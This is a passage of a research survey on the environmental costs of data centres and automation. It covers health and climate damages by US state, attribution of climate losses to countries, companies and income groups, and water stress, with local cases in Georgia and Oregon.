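| State | Electricity (TWh) | Damages ($ million) | Industry output ($ million) | Damages divided by output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 6.5 | 665 | 121 | 5.5 |
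| Wyoming | 2.2 | 244 | 114 | 2.1 |
| Iowa | 9.5 | 1,440 | 1,904 | 0.76 |
| Virginia | 46.4 | 4,290 | 13,952 | 0.31 |
| All states | 251 | 24,600 | 544,148 | 0.05 |

Nationally, the damages are about 5 per cent of the industry's output, but damages and output are distributed differently among the states. Virginia's data centres cause nearly 18 per cent of the damages, while the state has less than 3 per cent of the output. California has 2 per cent of the damages and 37 per cent of the output, probably because the industry's output is recorded mostly where its engineers and managers work. Companies put many of their servers where power is cheap. Commercial electricity in Texas and Virginia costs about 30 per cent less than the national average, and Muller thinks this is an important reason companies choose those states.

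The table assigns damages to the state where the data centre stands, whoever suffers them, so a ratio of 5.5 doesn't mean that North Dakotans lose $5.50 for every dollar their data centres bring in. Most of the total is climate damage, which falls on people all over the world and mostly in the future. The air pollution also crosses state lines. When he maps its damages by where people breathe it, the largest are in big cities, including Houston, Dallas, Chicago, Pittsburgh and Detroit. Even Boston has sizeable damages, since a tiny rise in particles adds up over a large population.

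The output column is also flawed because it counts what the hosting industry earns but not what its customers gain. If a hospital in Ohio works faster because of a server in North Dakota, that gain isn't included in North Dakota's output. The table reliably shows that the machines and the income are often in different places, but it can't show that hosting was a bad deal for any state.

### An earlier estimate of the harm to health

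Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, first posted as *The Unpaid Toll*, estimated only health harms, using an EPA screening model. Their total for 2023 is $6.7 billion, about a quarter of Muller's estimate, and they project $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion for 2028, depending on how fast data centres grow.

| | Han and colleagues | Muller |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 |
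| Electricity (TWh) | 176 | 251 |
| Air pollution from power stations ($ billion) | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| The same, in cents per kilowatt-hour | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Backup generators ($ billion) | 0.5 | not counted |
| Greenhouse gases ($ billion) | not counted | 20.0 |

Air pollution is the only harm that both studies count, and the older study gives the higher figure for it even though it covers less electricity. Much of the gap comes from the assumed effect of particles on deaths. Han and colleagues report the midpoint of a low and a high estimate, while Muller's main result uses the lower of his two estimates, whose midpoint would be about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The older study also counts asthma and other illnesses, and deaths from ozone. Its model starts from an emissions inventory that reflects regulations as of May 2018, so it probably overstates pollution from a grid that has since become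 cleaner. Muller uses 2025 records for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, although his data for some other pollutants date from 2021.

His figure is therefore probably the better guide to current emissions, while the older study covers more of the illnesses they cause. Both put the health damage in the billions of dollars, far less than the roughly $508 billion a year that Han and colleagues attribute to all stationary fuel burning in the United States. Data centres account for about 1.3 per cent of that total.

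The older study shows more clearly who is harmed. The average American household bears about $47 a year of the cost, but households in the worst-affected county bear about seven times as much. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply electricity to data centres in neighbouring Virginia. Harm from the backup generators at Virginia's data centres also crosses state lines. Loudoun County, which has the most data centres, bears an estimated $5.4 million a year of that harm, while Montgomery County, across the river in Maryland, bears $19.9 million.

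Since the harm depends so much on place, moving computing can reduce it. Han and colleagues estimate that the electricity to train a large model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 would cause about $0.23 million in health damage in Oregon and $2.5 million in Iowa. They also simulated one company's 13 American sites and found that shifting work between them could cut health damage by about a quarter with almost no change in carbon emissions. Scheduling computing only to cut carbon would miss most of that reduction, because the places with the cleanest air are often not those with the lowest carbon emissions.

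### Industries that did more damage than they added

Economists applied the same method to the rest of the economy well before the AI boom. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, calculated the gross external damages from the 2002 emissions of 820 American industries. For each of 10,000 sources, they added one tonne of a pollutant to their model, measured how much national damage rose, and multiplied the increase by the source's actual emissions.

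They then compared the damages with value added, which is an industry's sales minus what it pays other firms for inputs. In seven industries the damages were clearly larger. They were 6.7 times value added for waste incinerators, 5.1 times for oil-fired power stations and 2.2 times for coal-fired power stations. Coal-fired power stations did the most damage in total because the industry is so large. Their $53 billion of damages was more than a quarter of the total for the whole economy, and 94 per cent of it came from early deaths, mostly caused by sulphur dioxide.

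The ratio for coal ranges from 0.8 to 5.6 in the paper's tests, depending mainly on how they value deaths and how deadly they take particles to be. The main estimate values the years of life lost, which gives less weight to the deaths of old people, who are most of the victims. Valuing every death equally, as Muller did in 2026, raises the ratios by about two and a half times. The order of the industries hardly changes under any of these assumptions, so it is much more certain that coal power was among the most damaging industries than that its ratio was 2.2.

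A ratio above 1 shows that there is too much pollution, according to the American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the paper. If the firms had to pay for the damage, they would emit less, and in most cases produce less and charge more. The country would not necessarily be better off without the industry. For example, a power station's value added is what it earns, and a city without electricity would lose far more than that.

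Most of these damages came from particles rather than carbon dioxide, the reverse of the 2026 result for data centres. The results differ partly because power stations now emit much less sulphur dioxide, and partly because of the price put on carbon. Muller and colleagues used only $7.40 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which added $15 billion to coal's $53 billion. At $190, carbon would have been by far the larger part. *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* estimates that damage from air pollution was worth about 30 per cent of American output after the Second World War and less than 10 per cent in 2016. American industry became far more mechanised over the same decades, so more machinery need not mean more damage from dirty air.

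### The same accounts for whole countries

Mohan, Muller and colleagues extended the accounts to 165 countries in 2024. For every year from 1998 to 2018, they estimated the damage from fine particles and carbon dioxide and subtracted it from GDP. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Tepper School Researcher Advocates for New Framework to Measure Sustainable Economic Growth*, the world economy became less pollution-intensive until the 2008 financial crisis, after which the trend reversed because China and India accounted for a larger share of world output and polluted more per dollar of output.

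*Growth, sustainability, and the measurement of global gross product*, a VoxEU column on an earlier round of the work, reports that real income per person in China rose more than fivefold between 1998 and 2018, while pollution damage rose nearly sevenfold. Over the same period, pollution intensity fell in the United States and Western Europe. The column suggests that stricter rules, less coal power and the movement of heavy manufacturing abroad all probably contributed. To the extent that manufacturing moved, some of the damage avoided in rich countries shifted to poorer ones, but the country accounts don't show how much, because they count a factory's carbon in the country where it stands.

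### What the dollar totals leave out

Muller assigns each data centre its region's average emissions, which, as in footprint accounts, don't measure what a new site adds. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that analysts commonly measure this with marginal emission factors, the change in the whole power system's emissions when demand rises slightly. The average understates the damage where gas or coal plants meet the new demand, and overstates it where a utility builds wind farms to supply a new site. This difference matters most for Muller's estimate that planned data centres would add another 210 terawatt-hours and $21 billion of damage, a third of it from sites in Virginia.

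The models also estimate pollution only by county, so a neighbourhood beside a power station gets the same figure as a suburb thirty miles upwind. Muller and colleagues found in 2011 that neither their model nor a more elaborate one could reproduce the very high readings at some pollution monitors. The totals are therefore most likely to miss harm to the people who breathe the dirtiest air.

Muller's study puts no price on harm to water and wildlife, or on pollution from mines and chip factories. Han and colleagues estimate that one semiconductor plant in Chandler, Arizona, does $26 million to $39 million of damage to health a year, and that the same plant in Ohio would do $94 million to $156 million. The country accounts also omit water pollution and the loss of species.

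Muller also leaves out the generators at the data centres. Han's team counts diesel backup generators but assumes that they emit 10 per cent of what their permits allow, which makes them a small part of the total. If Virginia's generators emitted all that their permits allow during a long power cut, the cost to health would be $2.2 billion to $3 billion a year, ten times the usual estimate. Some newer sites generate their own power all year round. Bove cites a study for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group in Virginia, that estimates the health damage from one such site at $53 million to $99 million a year. That is 6 to 11 per cent of the air pollution damage that Muller attributes to the grid electricity of every data centre in the state. Gas turbines at another AI site polluted the air across a state border, according to *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data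 center* (2026).

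## Attribution studies: whose emissions harm whom

Attribution studies try to show whose emissions harmed whom. A study might estimate, for example, how much richer India would be if the United States had emitted no carbon dioxide since 1990. The social cost of carbon can't show this, because it puts one price on a tonne of carbon dioxide wherever it comes from and adds up the harm to everyone.

### Running history without one country

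In *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon* (Nature, March 2026), Burke, Zahid and colleagues first use a simple climate model called FaIR to convert emissions into a global average temperature. They run it once with actual emissions and once without those of the United States. The difference between the two runs is the warming that American emissions caused.

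Some places warm faster than others, so they next convert global warming into local warming. They use 30 detailed climate models to calculate how much each place warms per degree of global warming, then average the results over each country's population. *National attribution of historical climate damages* (Callahan and Mankin, 2022) uses much the same approach and finds that tropical countries warm by 0.6 to 0.7 degrees per degree of global warming, while places near the poles warm by more than 1.5.

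To turn warming into money, Burke's team uses national accounts from 1961 to 2019. Hot countries are often poor for reasons unrelated to heat, so the calculation mainly compares each country with itself. Did its economy grow more slowly in years that were unusually hot by its own standards? The team also allows for shocks that hit every country in the same year and for each country's own long-run trend. The result is a curve, on which

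effect of one extra degree on growth = β₁ + 2β₂T

where T is the country's average temperature. Because β₁ is positive and β₂ negative, an extra degree speeds up growth in a cold country and slows it in a hot one. Burke and colleagues estimate these numbers for the hot year itself and for each of the five years after it, then add up the effects.

Finally, they recalculate the size of each country's economy year by year, using the growth it would have had without the emitter's warming, and subtract its actual size. Most of the harm comes from lost growth compounding over time. If an emitter's warming cuts a hot country's growth from 4.1 to 4 per cent a year, its economy will be about 2 per cent smaller after 20 years than it would have been, and more than 7 per cent smaller after 80.

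The team discounts future damage as usual, but adds interest to past damage. A higher discount rate therefore makes past harm look larger and future harm look smaller. Their published examples use a rate of 2 per cent.

These calculations remove an emitter's carbon but leave everything else unchanged. A calculation for the United States, for example, keeps the country's factories, power stations and exports. The result measures the harm from the emissions but does not subtract what people gained by burning the fuel.

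### Where the damage from American emissions fell

By this method, American emissions since 1990 had caused $10.2 trillion of damage by 2020. Nearly $3 trillion, about 29 per cent, fell inside the United States, according to Stanford's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions*. Europe lost $1.4 trillion, India $500 billion and Brazil $330 billion. Roughly half of the total damage fell on the rest of the world.

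Most of the harm from these emissions has yet to happen. A tonne emitted in 1990 had done $180 of damage by 2020 and will do another $1,840 by 2100, according to Nature Asia's *Economics* (2026), a press release on the study. Future damage makes up an even larger share of the total for more recent emissions. The paper's supplement gives damage totals for taking one extra long-haul flight a year from 2010 to 2020, at 2 tonnes a flight. Dividing those totals by the tonnes emitted gives about $8 of damage per tonne by 2020 and about $1,200 more by 2100, with a range of roughly $330 to $3,800 for the later damage.

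Between 1990 and 2020, the United States was both the largest emitter and, in dollars, the largest loser from climate change. BBC Science Focus' *The US is now paying more than any other country* reports that the country suffered $16.2 trillion of damage from everyone's emissions, more than it caused. Burke attributes this to America having a larger share of the world economy than of emissions. The European Union caused about $6.4 trillion of damage and suffered about the same amount, while China caused $8.7 trillion. Together, the American and European losses mean that at least 43 per cent of the damage from American emissions fell on the global North.

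But a dollar total depends on the size of an economy as well as the harm to it. If heat cuts output by 1 per cent in two countries, the one with ten times the output loses ten times as many dollars, although its people are no worse hit. Losses relative to output are much larger in low-income parts of the world, according to Stanford's summary. *Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth* reports a similar gap, in which the poorest tenth of the world's regions lost 8 per cent of income per person a year to extreme heat and the richest tenth lost 3.5 per cent. The American total is therefore poor evidence that climate change has hurt Americans the most.

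### When cold countries gain

Callahan and Mankin (2022) found a sharper divide between rich and poor countries. They estimated how incomes from 1990 to 2014 would have differed without the emissions of each of 174 countries in turn. American emissions lowered income per person by around 1 to 2 per cent in countries in South America, Africa and South and Southeast Asia. They raised it by more than 3 to 4 per cent in Canada, Russia and Scandinavia, where warmth raises output.

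The five largest emitters (the United States, China, Russia, Brazil and India) together caused $6 trillion of losses. The United States and China each caused more than $1.8 trillion of losses and more than $1.8 trillion of gains. Callahan and Mankin count losses and gains separately because extra income in Canada does not help a farmer in India. The richer countries caused losses in the poorest two-fifths of countries and larger percentage gains for themselves. The poorest fifth caused almost no harm and lost the most.

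The newer study finds much the same losses in hot countries but few gains in cold ones. In its data, a warm year raises output in a cold country at first, but within a few years the gain fades and turns into a loss too small to distinguish from zero. Callahan and Mankin also tested delayed effects and got damages of a similar size, so the longer run of data in the new paper probably matters too. They add that many rich countries are close to the temperature at which warming stops helping growth, where a small change in the estimate can turn a gain into a loss.

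In Burke's results, the lasting effect is clearly negative only for countries with an average temperature above about 15 degrees. Losses in hot, poor countries are therefore much better established than those in cool, rich ones, including the large loss estimated for the United States.

Changing which country is held responsible for emissions alters the damage totals less than one might expect. When Callahan and Mankin assigned emissions to the countries that consume the goods, the damage attributed to China fell by 9 per cent and to Russia by 15 per cent. It rose by 10 to 20 per cent for some European countries and by 1.5 per cent for the United States.

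### Heatwaves and the companies that sell the fuel

Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, studied 213 heatwaves that a disaster database recorded between 2000 and 2023. For each one, they fitted a statistical distribution of how hot the area gets, let it shift with global temperature, and compared the heatwave's odds when it occurred with its odds in the climate of 1850 to 1900. They found that climate change had made all 213 hotter and more likely. It had made 55 of them at least 10,000 times more likely, and the team treats those 55 as virtually impossible without climate change. Climate change made the June 2021 heatwave in the American Pacific Northwest about 3.1 degrees hotter.

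The researchers then removed, one at a time, the emissions of 180 "carbon majors", the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement. Together these producers account for about half of the extra heat. The researchers also found that even the smallest producer's emissions were enough on their own to make 16 of the heatwaves possible. This is their least secure result, because it depends on the extreme edge of a distribution fitted to some 70 years of weather records, where a tiny shift changes the odds greatly. The added heat is a steadier measure, and no single producer added more than 0.18 degrees to any heatwave.

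This study can't show where heatwaves do the most harm. Only 9 of the 226 events the researchers started with were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, which they attribute to poor reporting. They also had to drop eight of India's sixteen events because the statistical model fitted them badly.

In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) measured how the five hottest days of each year affect regional incomes. They estimated that extreme heat caused by the emissions of 111 carbon majors cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Saudi Aramco's emissions accounted for about $2 trillion of that. An extra degree on the hottest days reduces growth by more than a percentage point in tropical regions but has modest effects in temperate ones.

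These studies count emissions from the fuel a company sells as well as the fuel it burns. An analyst could therefore assign the carbon from a data centre's gas-fired electricity to the company that produced the gas. The same tonne can appear in both Chevron's total and America's, so adding the two can count it twice.

### The richest tenth

Attributing emissions to countries or companies does not show how responsibility differs by income. *High-income groups disproportionately contribute to climate extremes worldwide* (Schöngart, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025) divided the world's population by income and ran climate models without the emissions of the richest groups. The richest 10% caused about two-thirds of the warming between 1990 and 2020 (0.40 of 0.61°C), and the richest 1% caused a fifth. The world would have warmed by 2.9°C over that period if everyone had emitted like the richest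 10%, and hardly at all if everyone had emitted like the poorer half of humanity.

Part of the reason is that the accounts assign most emissions to consumers but assign those from building productive equipment to the owners of the firms. They therefore attribute the carbon from building an automated factory to its shareholders, wherever they live.

The extra heat occurred mostly far from the people whose emissions caused it. In parts of the Amazon, Southeast Asia and central Africa, emissions from the world's richest tenth made some months up to 30 times more likely to reach temperatures that used to occur once a century. Emissions from the richest tenth of Americans alone added about 2.5 such months per century in the Amazon and southeast Africa, and those from the richest tenth of Chinese people added about 2.7. The rich people who cause the warming therefore don't all live in rich countries.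 In India, however, even the top tenth emit only 1.2 times the global average.

The models show little change in extreme heat over India, although the country already suffers more climate disasters. Schöngart and colleagues suspect that air pollution explains the small change, since some particles reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming.

Schöngart's team also cites an estimate that extreme events due to climate change have caused $143 billion in damage a year over the past two decades. Burke's method implies far larger annual losses, as it counts the effect of every warm year on the whole economy as well as the cost of disasters.

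### Deaths

None of these studies estimates how many heat deaths a given country's or company's emissions have caused. Quilcaille and colleagues suggest that researchers could extend their method to heat deaths, but warn that estimating a hazard's effects on people is hard because the toll depends on who is exposed and how well they can protect themselves.

The economic studies can't fill the gap because a death changes GDP only by what the person would have produced. The death of an elderly person or an infant in a heatwave hardly affects it, so lost output in dollars could be small where many people died.

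Air pollution from fossil fuels causes about 5 million excess deaths a year, according to an estimate that Quilcaille's team cites. Particles in this pollution also cool the climate slightly, offsetting about a tenth of the fossil-fuel sector's warming. Nobody has divided the deaths among fuel companies, because the number of deaths a barrel of oil causes depends on where customers burn it and what filters they use.

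### Does a hot year do lasting harm?

The dollar totals, and especially the projections to 2100, depend on what happens after a hot year. According to *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), an economy that slows in a hot year may catch up, so that the loss soon disappears, or it may return to its normal growth rate without catching up and stay smaller for good. The difference becomes much larger when the heat is permanent. In the earlier example, a country that always caught up would stay about a tenth of a per cent smaller, instead of 7 per cent smaller after 80 years.

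| Study | Heat it measures | What happens after a hot year |
|---|---|---|
| Callahan and Mankin, 2022 | Annual average | Growth returns to normal, but the lost output stays lost |
| Callahan and Mankin, 2025 | Five hottest days | The economy recovers in two to three years |
| Burke and colleagues, 2026 | Annual average | Losses build up over five years and last |

Counting the delayed effects greatly raised Burke's damage estimates, nearly quintupling the figure for Saudi Aramco's emissions compared with the team's 2023 draft. The reason to include these effects is that, in data that now run to 2019, the summed effect on growth is still negative for nearly all countries ten years after a hot year. A second statistical method, which follows economies for 15 years after a shock, gives a similar result for hot countries.

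*Climate determinism reborn* (2025) argues that the whole approach is faulty. Growth is a rate of change and temperature is a level, so a model that links them implies that a hot country grows more slowly forever because it is hot. Such models seem to fit the past only because other, unexplained factors happen to offset the effect of heat. The paper cites work that recasts the same relation in a standard growth model and finds much smaller effects, and a study in which adding delayed effects turns a permanent loss into a temporary one. Burke's team reports the opposite of this last finding from the same kind of test.

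*Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) also argues that the 2015 version of Burke's model overstates harm in hot countries and understates it in cold ones. The 2026 version partly addresses this, since cold countries no longer clearly gain from warming. But if the criticism about hot countries is right, the gap between South and North is narrower than either attribution study suggests.

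In an older critique, Newell, Prest and Sexton tested models by how well they predicted years left out of the calculation, and favoured ones that show little lasting effect from heat. Burke and colleagues replied by simulating an economy in which they knew the true effect of heat, and the model with the better predictions got that effect wrong. This shows that the test can mislead, but not that it misled in the real data, because they built the simulation so that growth and temperature would rise together by coincidence.

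The estimates also imply large future losses. On a fairly high path of emissions, the damage by 2100 is equivalent to the world growing at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, which would leave the average person with less than half the income they would otherwise have had. A referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that accompanies the paper doubted that people would adapt so little over 80 years, arguing that they had little reason to adapt between 1960 and 2020 because damages were small. The published supplement includes a version in which sensitivity to heat fades to zero by 2100, and others in which economies recover after a decade or more, all of which lower the estimated damage.

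Estimates of past losses are more reliable. Callahan and Mankin's 2025 study finds trillions of dollars of harm by 2020, most severe in the tropics, even though it assumes a full recovery within three years. The $1,840 of future harm projected from a tonne emitted in 1990 is much less certain than the $180 it has already caused, because a small error in the lasting effect compounds for another 80 years.

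### What temperature leaves out

A method that works from average temperature and GDP misses harms that don't follow from either, most obviously sea-level rise. Another referee noted that international negotiations over loss and damage began with sea-level rise, and that recent ones have focused on disasters such as the floods in Pakistan. Most extreme weather doesn't track a country's annual average temperature.

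Some researchers have tried to add the missing costs. *The social costs of tropical cyclones* finds that counting cyclones raises the damage per tonne by 22 per cent, from $173 to $212. Losses to coral, fisheries and coastal infrastructure nearly double the estimated cost, according to Inside Climate News' *Ocean Damage Nearly Doubles the Cost of Climate Change*. Burke's co-author Noah Diffenbaugh also lists the loss of species and cultural homelands among the omissions, and calls the team's estimates conservative because of them. That is fair if hot years have a lasting effect on growth, but if economies recover, the overstatement could easily outweigh everything the method omits.

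### What the machines add

Aczel's team attributes 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to the world's data centres in 2025. Hsiang (2024), in *Quantifying climate change Loss and Damage*, puts world emissions at 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so data centres account for about half a per cent. AI accounts for about 40 million tonnes, or a tenth of a per cent of world emissions. Callahan and Mankin estimate that a century of Chevron's fuel warmed the world by 0.025 degrees. At the same ratio of warming to emissions, one year of data centre emissions adds less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

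Nobody could detect such a change in any country's weather or income, but each tonne still does damage, and Burke and colleagues find that the estimated damage per tonne varies by only a few per cent with the size of the emission. The table values one year's emissions at $190 a tonne, the figure that EPA published in 2023 and Muller used, and at $1,200 a tonne, the figure implied by Burke's supplement. According to *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, a 2025 memorandum has since told American federal agencies to ignore the social cost of carbon unless a statute requires them to use it.

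| Emissions counted | Million tonnes | Damage at $190 a tonne | Damage at $1,200 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025 | 40 | $8 billion | $48 billion |
| All data centres, 2025 | 189 | $36 billion | $227 billion |
| One-tenth of world emissions | 3,700 | $0.7 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| All world emissions | 37,000 | $7 trillion | $44 trillion |

One year of data centre emissions would cause an estimated $227 billion in damage by 2100, though the uncertainty in Burke's price alone gives a range of about $60 billion to $730 billion. If that damage is distributed as the damage from American emissions has been so far, India would bear about $11 billion and Brazil about $7 billion, even if the data centres were in Virginia.

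In Muller's accounts, the higher price would also raise the greenhouse gas damages of American data centres from $20 billion to about $126 billion, and their total damages from 5 per cent of the industry's output to nearly a quarter.

Attribution studies can detect harm from a single sector if it emits for long enough. Callahan and Mankin attributed $130 billion of losses to Pakistan, which emitted about 128 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year between 1990 and 2014, less than data centres emit now. They could not attribute any losses to Bolivia, which emitted only slightly less than Pakistan. If data centres kept emitting at their 2025 rate for 25 years, researchers could probably attribute losses to them too.

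If automation includes all fossil-powered industry, data centres cause a small part of its climate harm and older machines cause most of it. A steam loom, a diesel tractor and a robot running on coal power all do work that people did before. The 180 carbon majors account for 0.67 of the 1.30 degrees of warming since the late nineteenth century. Much of their fuel drove machines of this kind, but some heated houses, and some of their emissions came from the chemical reaction used to make cement. No study here separates automation from these other sources, but each tenth of world emissions that counts as automation adds $0.7 trillion or $4.4 trillion of damage a year, depending on the price assigned to a tonne of emissions.

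Widening the definition also raises the question of when to start counting emissions. Burke and colleagues count from 1990, when governments could no longer claim ignorance of the science, and also test 1980 and 1960 in their supplement. When Callahan and Mankin counted from 1960, the damage attributed to many European countries rose by more than 400 per cent, but it rose only modestly for developing countries. Neither study counts emissions from the coal-powered mills of the nineteenth century.

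## Maps, utility records and local cases: drinking water

Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, but water that evaporates in a dry county is lost mainly to the people, farms and wildlife nearby. Working out who loses it requires local evidence, such as maps of where the machines are, water utility records, and documents disclosed in lawsuits and permit disputes.

### Where the data centres stand

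In October 2026 Lorenzo Rosa of the Carnegie Institution for Science, a US research institute, and his colleagues published a map of 9,347 data centres worldwide. For each one they compared the renewable water available locally with the water people consume there, month by month. Nield (2026) reports in *One-Quarter of Data Centers Are Located in Water-Stressed Areas, Study Shows* that 2,315 of the sites, about a quarter, are in places where demand exceeds supply in at least one month of the year. At 523 of them, demand exceeds supply for nine months or more.

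A reservoir can usually carry a town through a one-month gap. When the gap lasts five months or more, people mostly fill it by drawing down groundwater and rivers, according to *A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas* (Rosa and Sangiorgio, 2026), written by two of the map's makers. About 15 per cent of data centres are in places with gaps that long. The United States has 39 per cent of the world's data centres, and slightly more than a fifth of those are in areas with a gap in at least one month. Subtracting the US sites from the global totals gives a share of about 27 per cent for the rest of the world.

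Rosa and Sangiorgio expect the global share to reach a third if the world warms by 3 degrees. Nield writes that this could happen within ten years, but Rosa and Sangiorgio say the 2040s at the earliest.

Other counts are higher. S&P Global rates 43 per cent of 9,055 data centres as highly exposed to water stress, and James reports that two-thirds of 809 planned American projects are in areas with water shortages. These figures are compatible with Rosa's because S&P rates exposure rather than counting the months in which water runs short, and James's figure covers sites that mostly don't exist yet.

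All these figures count buildings and don't measure how much water they use. A small server hall cooled with outside air and a campus that evaporates millions of gallons on a hot day are each one dot on the map, even though the server hall takes almost no water from its neighbours.

Rosa's team thinks the neighbours of data centres probably carry more of the risk than the data centres do. Technology companies can usually afford to secure water as long as there is any, so a shortage would fall on other users of the same rivers and aquifers. In 41 per cent of cases the main users are cities, and in 28 per cent they are farms. But nobody has yet measured the harm at all those sites, and the team writes that whether this exposure leads to measurable harm to others "remains an open question".

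### The hottest days of the year

In 2030, data centres will take only about 1 per cent of the water that American public systems withdraw, but Yuelin Han, Pengfei Li, Adam Wierman and Shaolei Ren argue in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that this yearly total is misleading.

Data centres evaporate about 75 per cent of the water they withdraw, compared with an average of 12 per cent for public water users. Most household water goes down the drain, and a town downstream can use it again after treatment.

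The other is timing. Many newer data centres cool themselves with outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather, when other users also want more of it. Engineers describe this with the peaking factor, the water used on the busiest day divided by average daily use. It is usually between 1.5 and 2.5 for other users combined, but for data centres it often reaches 6 and sometimes exceeds 10.

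Suppose an office park and a data centre each use 36.5 million gallons a year, an average of 100,000 gallons a day. If the office park's peaking factor is 2 and the data centre's is 8, the office park needs 200,000 gallons on its busiest day and the data centre needs 800,000. The utility therefore needs four times as much treatment and pumping capacity to serve the data centre.

Few companies publish their peak water use, so the four researchers estimated these peak-to-average factors from utility and planning records of varying quality. The best evidence is a measured factor of 10 in 2024 for data centres served by Prince William Water in Virginia. For a large data centre in West Des Moines, Iowa, they had only monthly records. Water use in its peak month was 4.3 times the monthly average, and they multiplied that by 1.5, a standard planning allowance, to get a daily factor of about 6.5.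 A site in Wisconsin has a factor above 30, but that compares the 700,000 gallons a day it requested with an expected average of 23,000, and companies often reserve more water than they will use. Sites with traditional cooling towers, which evaporate water all year, have much lower factors of a little over 2.

The researchers then estimate how much new capacity American data centres will need:

new capacity = 4.5 × (average daily use in 2030 − average daily use in 2024)

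where 4.5 is their average peaking factor. If data centres keep using as much water per unit of computing as in 2024, average use rises from 68 to 223 million gallons a day in the slowest growth case, which gives 697 million gallons a day of new capacity. The fastest case gives 1,451 million. New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. In a lower scenario, where water use per unit of computing falls by 10 per cent a year, the need is 227 to 604 million.

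These totals are a guide to scale, not a forecast of construction. They add up peaks that fall on different days in different places, and some of the capacity may already exist. More than half of the need comes from companies that rent out space for other firms' computers. The researchers used reports from seven of these companies, which account for only 22 per cent of that sector's computing.

In an EPA survey from 2006, the most recent of its kind, the average water system serving between 10,001 and 50,000 people could treat 0.84 million gallons a day more than it needed on its peak day. A data center with 100 megawatts of computing, modest by current standards, needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day if it cools by evaporation, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate. Norwalk, Iowa, a city of about 15,000, had 0.65 million gallons a day set aside for new large users in March 2026.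 One such data center would need between about three-quarters of that reserve and nearly four times its size.

### Newton County, Georgia

Newton County, east of Atlanta, has about 120,000 people. Meta began building a data centre on its edge in 2018. *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*, by the New York Times reporter Tan, reports from an interview with the head of the county's water authority that the site now uses about 10 per cent of the county's daily water. A site of this kind typically uses around 500,000 gallons a day, which implies about 5 million for the county. Nine more companies had applied to build there, and the head of the authority said, "We just don't have the water." Some of them asked for as much as 6 million gallons a day, which would have more than doubled the county's demand.

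The treatment plants look larger than that comparison suggests. According to the City of Covington's *One Water Resources Analysis* (2024), a plan drawn up with the county and the water authority, the county's main plant may treat 25 million gallons on its busiest day, and an upgrade will raise that to 39.5 million. The 5 million figure is therefore probably what the authority delivers to its own customers. The plant also supplies Covington and several small towns, and provides most of neighbouring Walton County's drinking water.

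A data centre taking 6 million gallons a day would use 24 per cent of the plant's permitted peak output, or 15 per cent after the upgrade. It could still use up all the spare capacity, because other customers have a claim on the rest. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* cites a request for about 6 million gallons in 2025 that the county could not meet with its existing system. Rivian expects its planned electric-car factory to need 2 million gallons of drinking water a day, or 4.1 million if it can't get recycled water. New houses will also need water. The plan identifies a possible shortfall by 2035 (Tan reports 2030) and warns that large industrial users repeatedly changed their projections during planning. Data centres are thus one cause of the expected shortage, perhaps the largest, but the county was running short of water capacity for industry in general.

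Requests can also shrink, as when one speculative project near Atlanta first asked for 9 million gallons a day, then revised this to 0.39 million. According to WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, Amazon says that its new data centre in Covington will use water on only 6 per cent of the days in a year, and that a system it is building to reuse wastewater will save 45 million gallons of fresh water annually. If all of that is for cooling, it comes to about 2 million gallons on each of some 22 hot days, but only 123,000 gallons a day when averaged over the year.

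### The wells next to the data centre

The better-known complaint in Newton County comes from Beverly and Jeff Morris, who live about 1,000 feet from Meta's site and get their water from a well. Months after construction began, sediment started to clog their appliances, and within about a year the taps had slowed to a trickle. They have replaced most of the appliances three times. Three neighbours also reported trouble.

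In September 2026 the Morrises and three other families sued Meta and the public agency that manages the industrial park (Jackson and Hansen 2026, *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water*). The families allege that clearing trees, blasting and digging disturbed the aquifer and filled their wells with silt. Meta calls the suit baseless. A study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from the families' land, and the company says all its water comes from the local utility.

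There is little doubt that the water was muddy, since the newspaper photographed jars of it that the couple had collected while flushing their filter. The cause is not proven. The agency did not study the wells before construction, so there is no earlier record for comparison, and its spokesman has said the timing could be a coincidence. The failure of several wells soon after heavy digging nearby suggests a link, but the wells of the four households that came forward are not a random sample of those in the area.

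Fortune lists the case alongside disputes over how much water data centres use, but the families blame the building work rather than the cooling. If they are right, cutting the site's water use would not have helped them, and a warehouse that needed the same blasting could have done the same damage.

In July 2026, Wyoming officials held a Meta data centre responsible for contaminating a public water system with a rare bacterium, according to Fortune's *Wyoming officials say Meta’s 715,000-square-foot data center is responsible* (2026).

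### Two disputes in Oregon

The Dalles, a city of 16,000 on the Columbia River, has the best-documented water use of any town with a large data centre, because a newspaper fought for the figures. The city sued to withhold them, with Google paying for the lawsuit, but gave up the case and released them in 2022. Google's data centres there consumed 355 million gallons in 2021, about a quarter of the city's water use and an average of nearly 1 million gallons a day. Much of the American West was in severe drought that year.

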